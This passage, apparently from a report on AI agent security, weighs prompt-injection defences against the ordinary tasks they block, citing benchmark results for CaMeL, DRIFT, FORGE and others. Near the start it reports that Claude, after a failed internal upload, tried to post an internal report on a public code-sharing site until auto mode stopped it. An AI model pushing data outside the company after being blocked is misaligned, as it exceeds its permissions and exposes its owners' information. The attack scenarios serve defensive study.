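Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for another route when a request is denied. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, until auto mode stopped it. Unlike refusing a single command, a rule against sending the report outside the company covers both routes.

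### What fixed rules cost

Companies use agents because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and fixed rules can remove that ability. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to fetch sales figures from a service whose address has changed. If its plan allows only the old address, every attempt will fail. When an agent repairs software, its owner can't list the necessary files in advance, because the agent learns where to look next from each error.

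Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured this cost with 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and follow helpful instructions it finds on the way. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | A model screens what the agent reads | 60% | 27% |
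| Tool Filter | A model selects the tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| CaMeL | The plan stays fixed | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Tool permissions change during the task | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | A model decides whether the plan may change | 30% | 1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models on which the paper compares the defences. This was almost inevitable, because every task required a change of plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require such a change, which makes fixed plans look better than they would in much real work. How many tasks a company would lose by using fixed plans depends on how much of its work is predictable. Li and colleagues tested single agents against a well-known form of attack and told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, so the table's results don't cover teams of agents or defences that rely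 on a person.

More flexible rules interfere less with ordinary tasks, but they still prevent some of them. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 84 to 63 per cent. A stricter set of rules, which blocked any consequential action after the agent had read outside text, stopped slightly more attacks, but the agent completed only 33 per cent of ordinary tasks. In the price comparison, FORGE's rule on private data would stop the browsing agent from opening the second page of the price list after it had read the first page and the purchase records, if its request for the second page carried any of that data.

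Rules can make agents more useful. In a simulated airline's customer service, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 75 to 82 per cent, because agents often corrected themselves after it blocked a mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a similar benefit in cases where the blocked action would have corrupted records and made the task impossible to finish. Both results come from work with clear rules about what an agent may change, and debugging has few such rules.

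Xiang and colleagues suggest a compromise, though they haven't tested it. Software would enforce every rule that can be stated in advance, and people would settle questions that depend on what the user meant. A model would judge proposed changes to the plan from a structured summary of each change, without access to the outside text. In the price comparison, the summary would include the orchestrator's proposal to run a new program and the fact that the proposal came from the supplier's page, but not the page's argument for running it.
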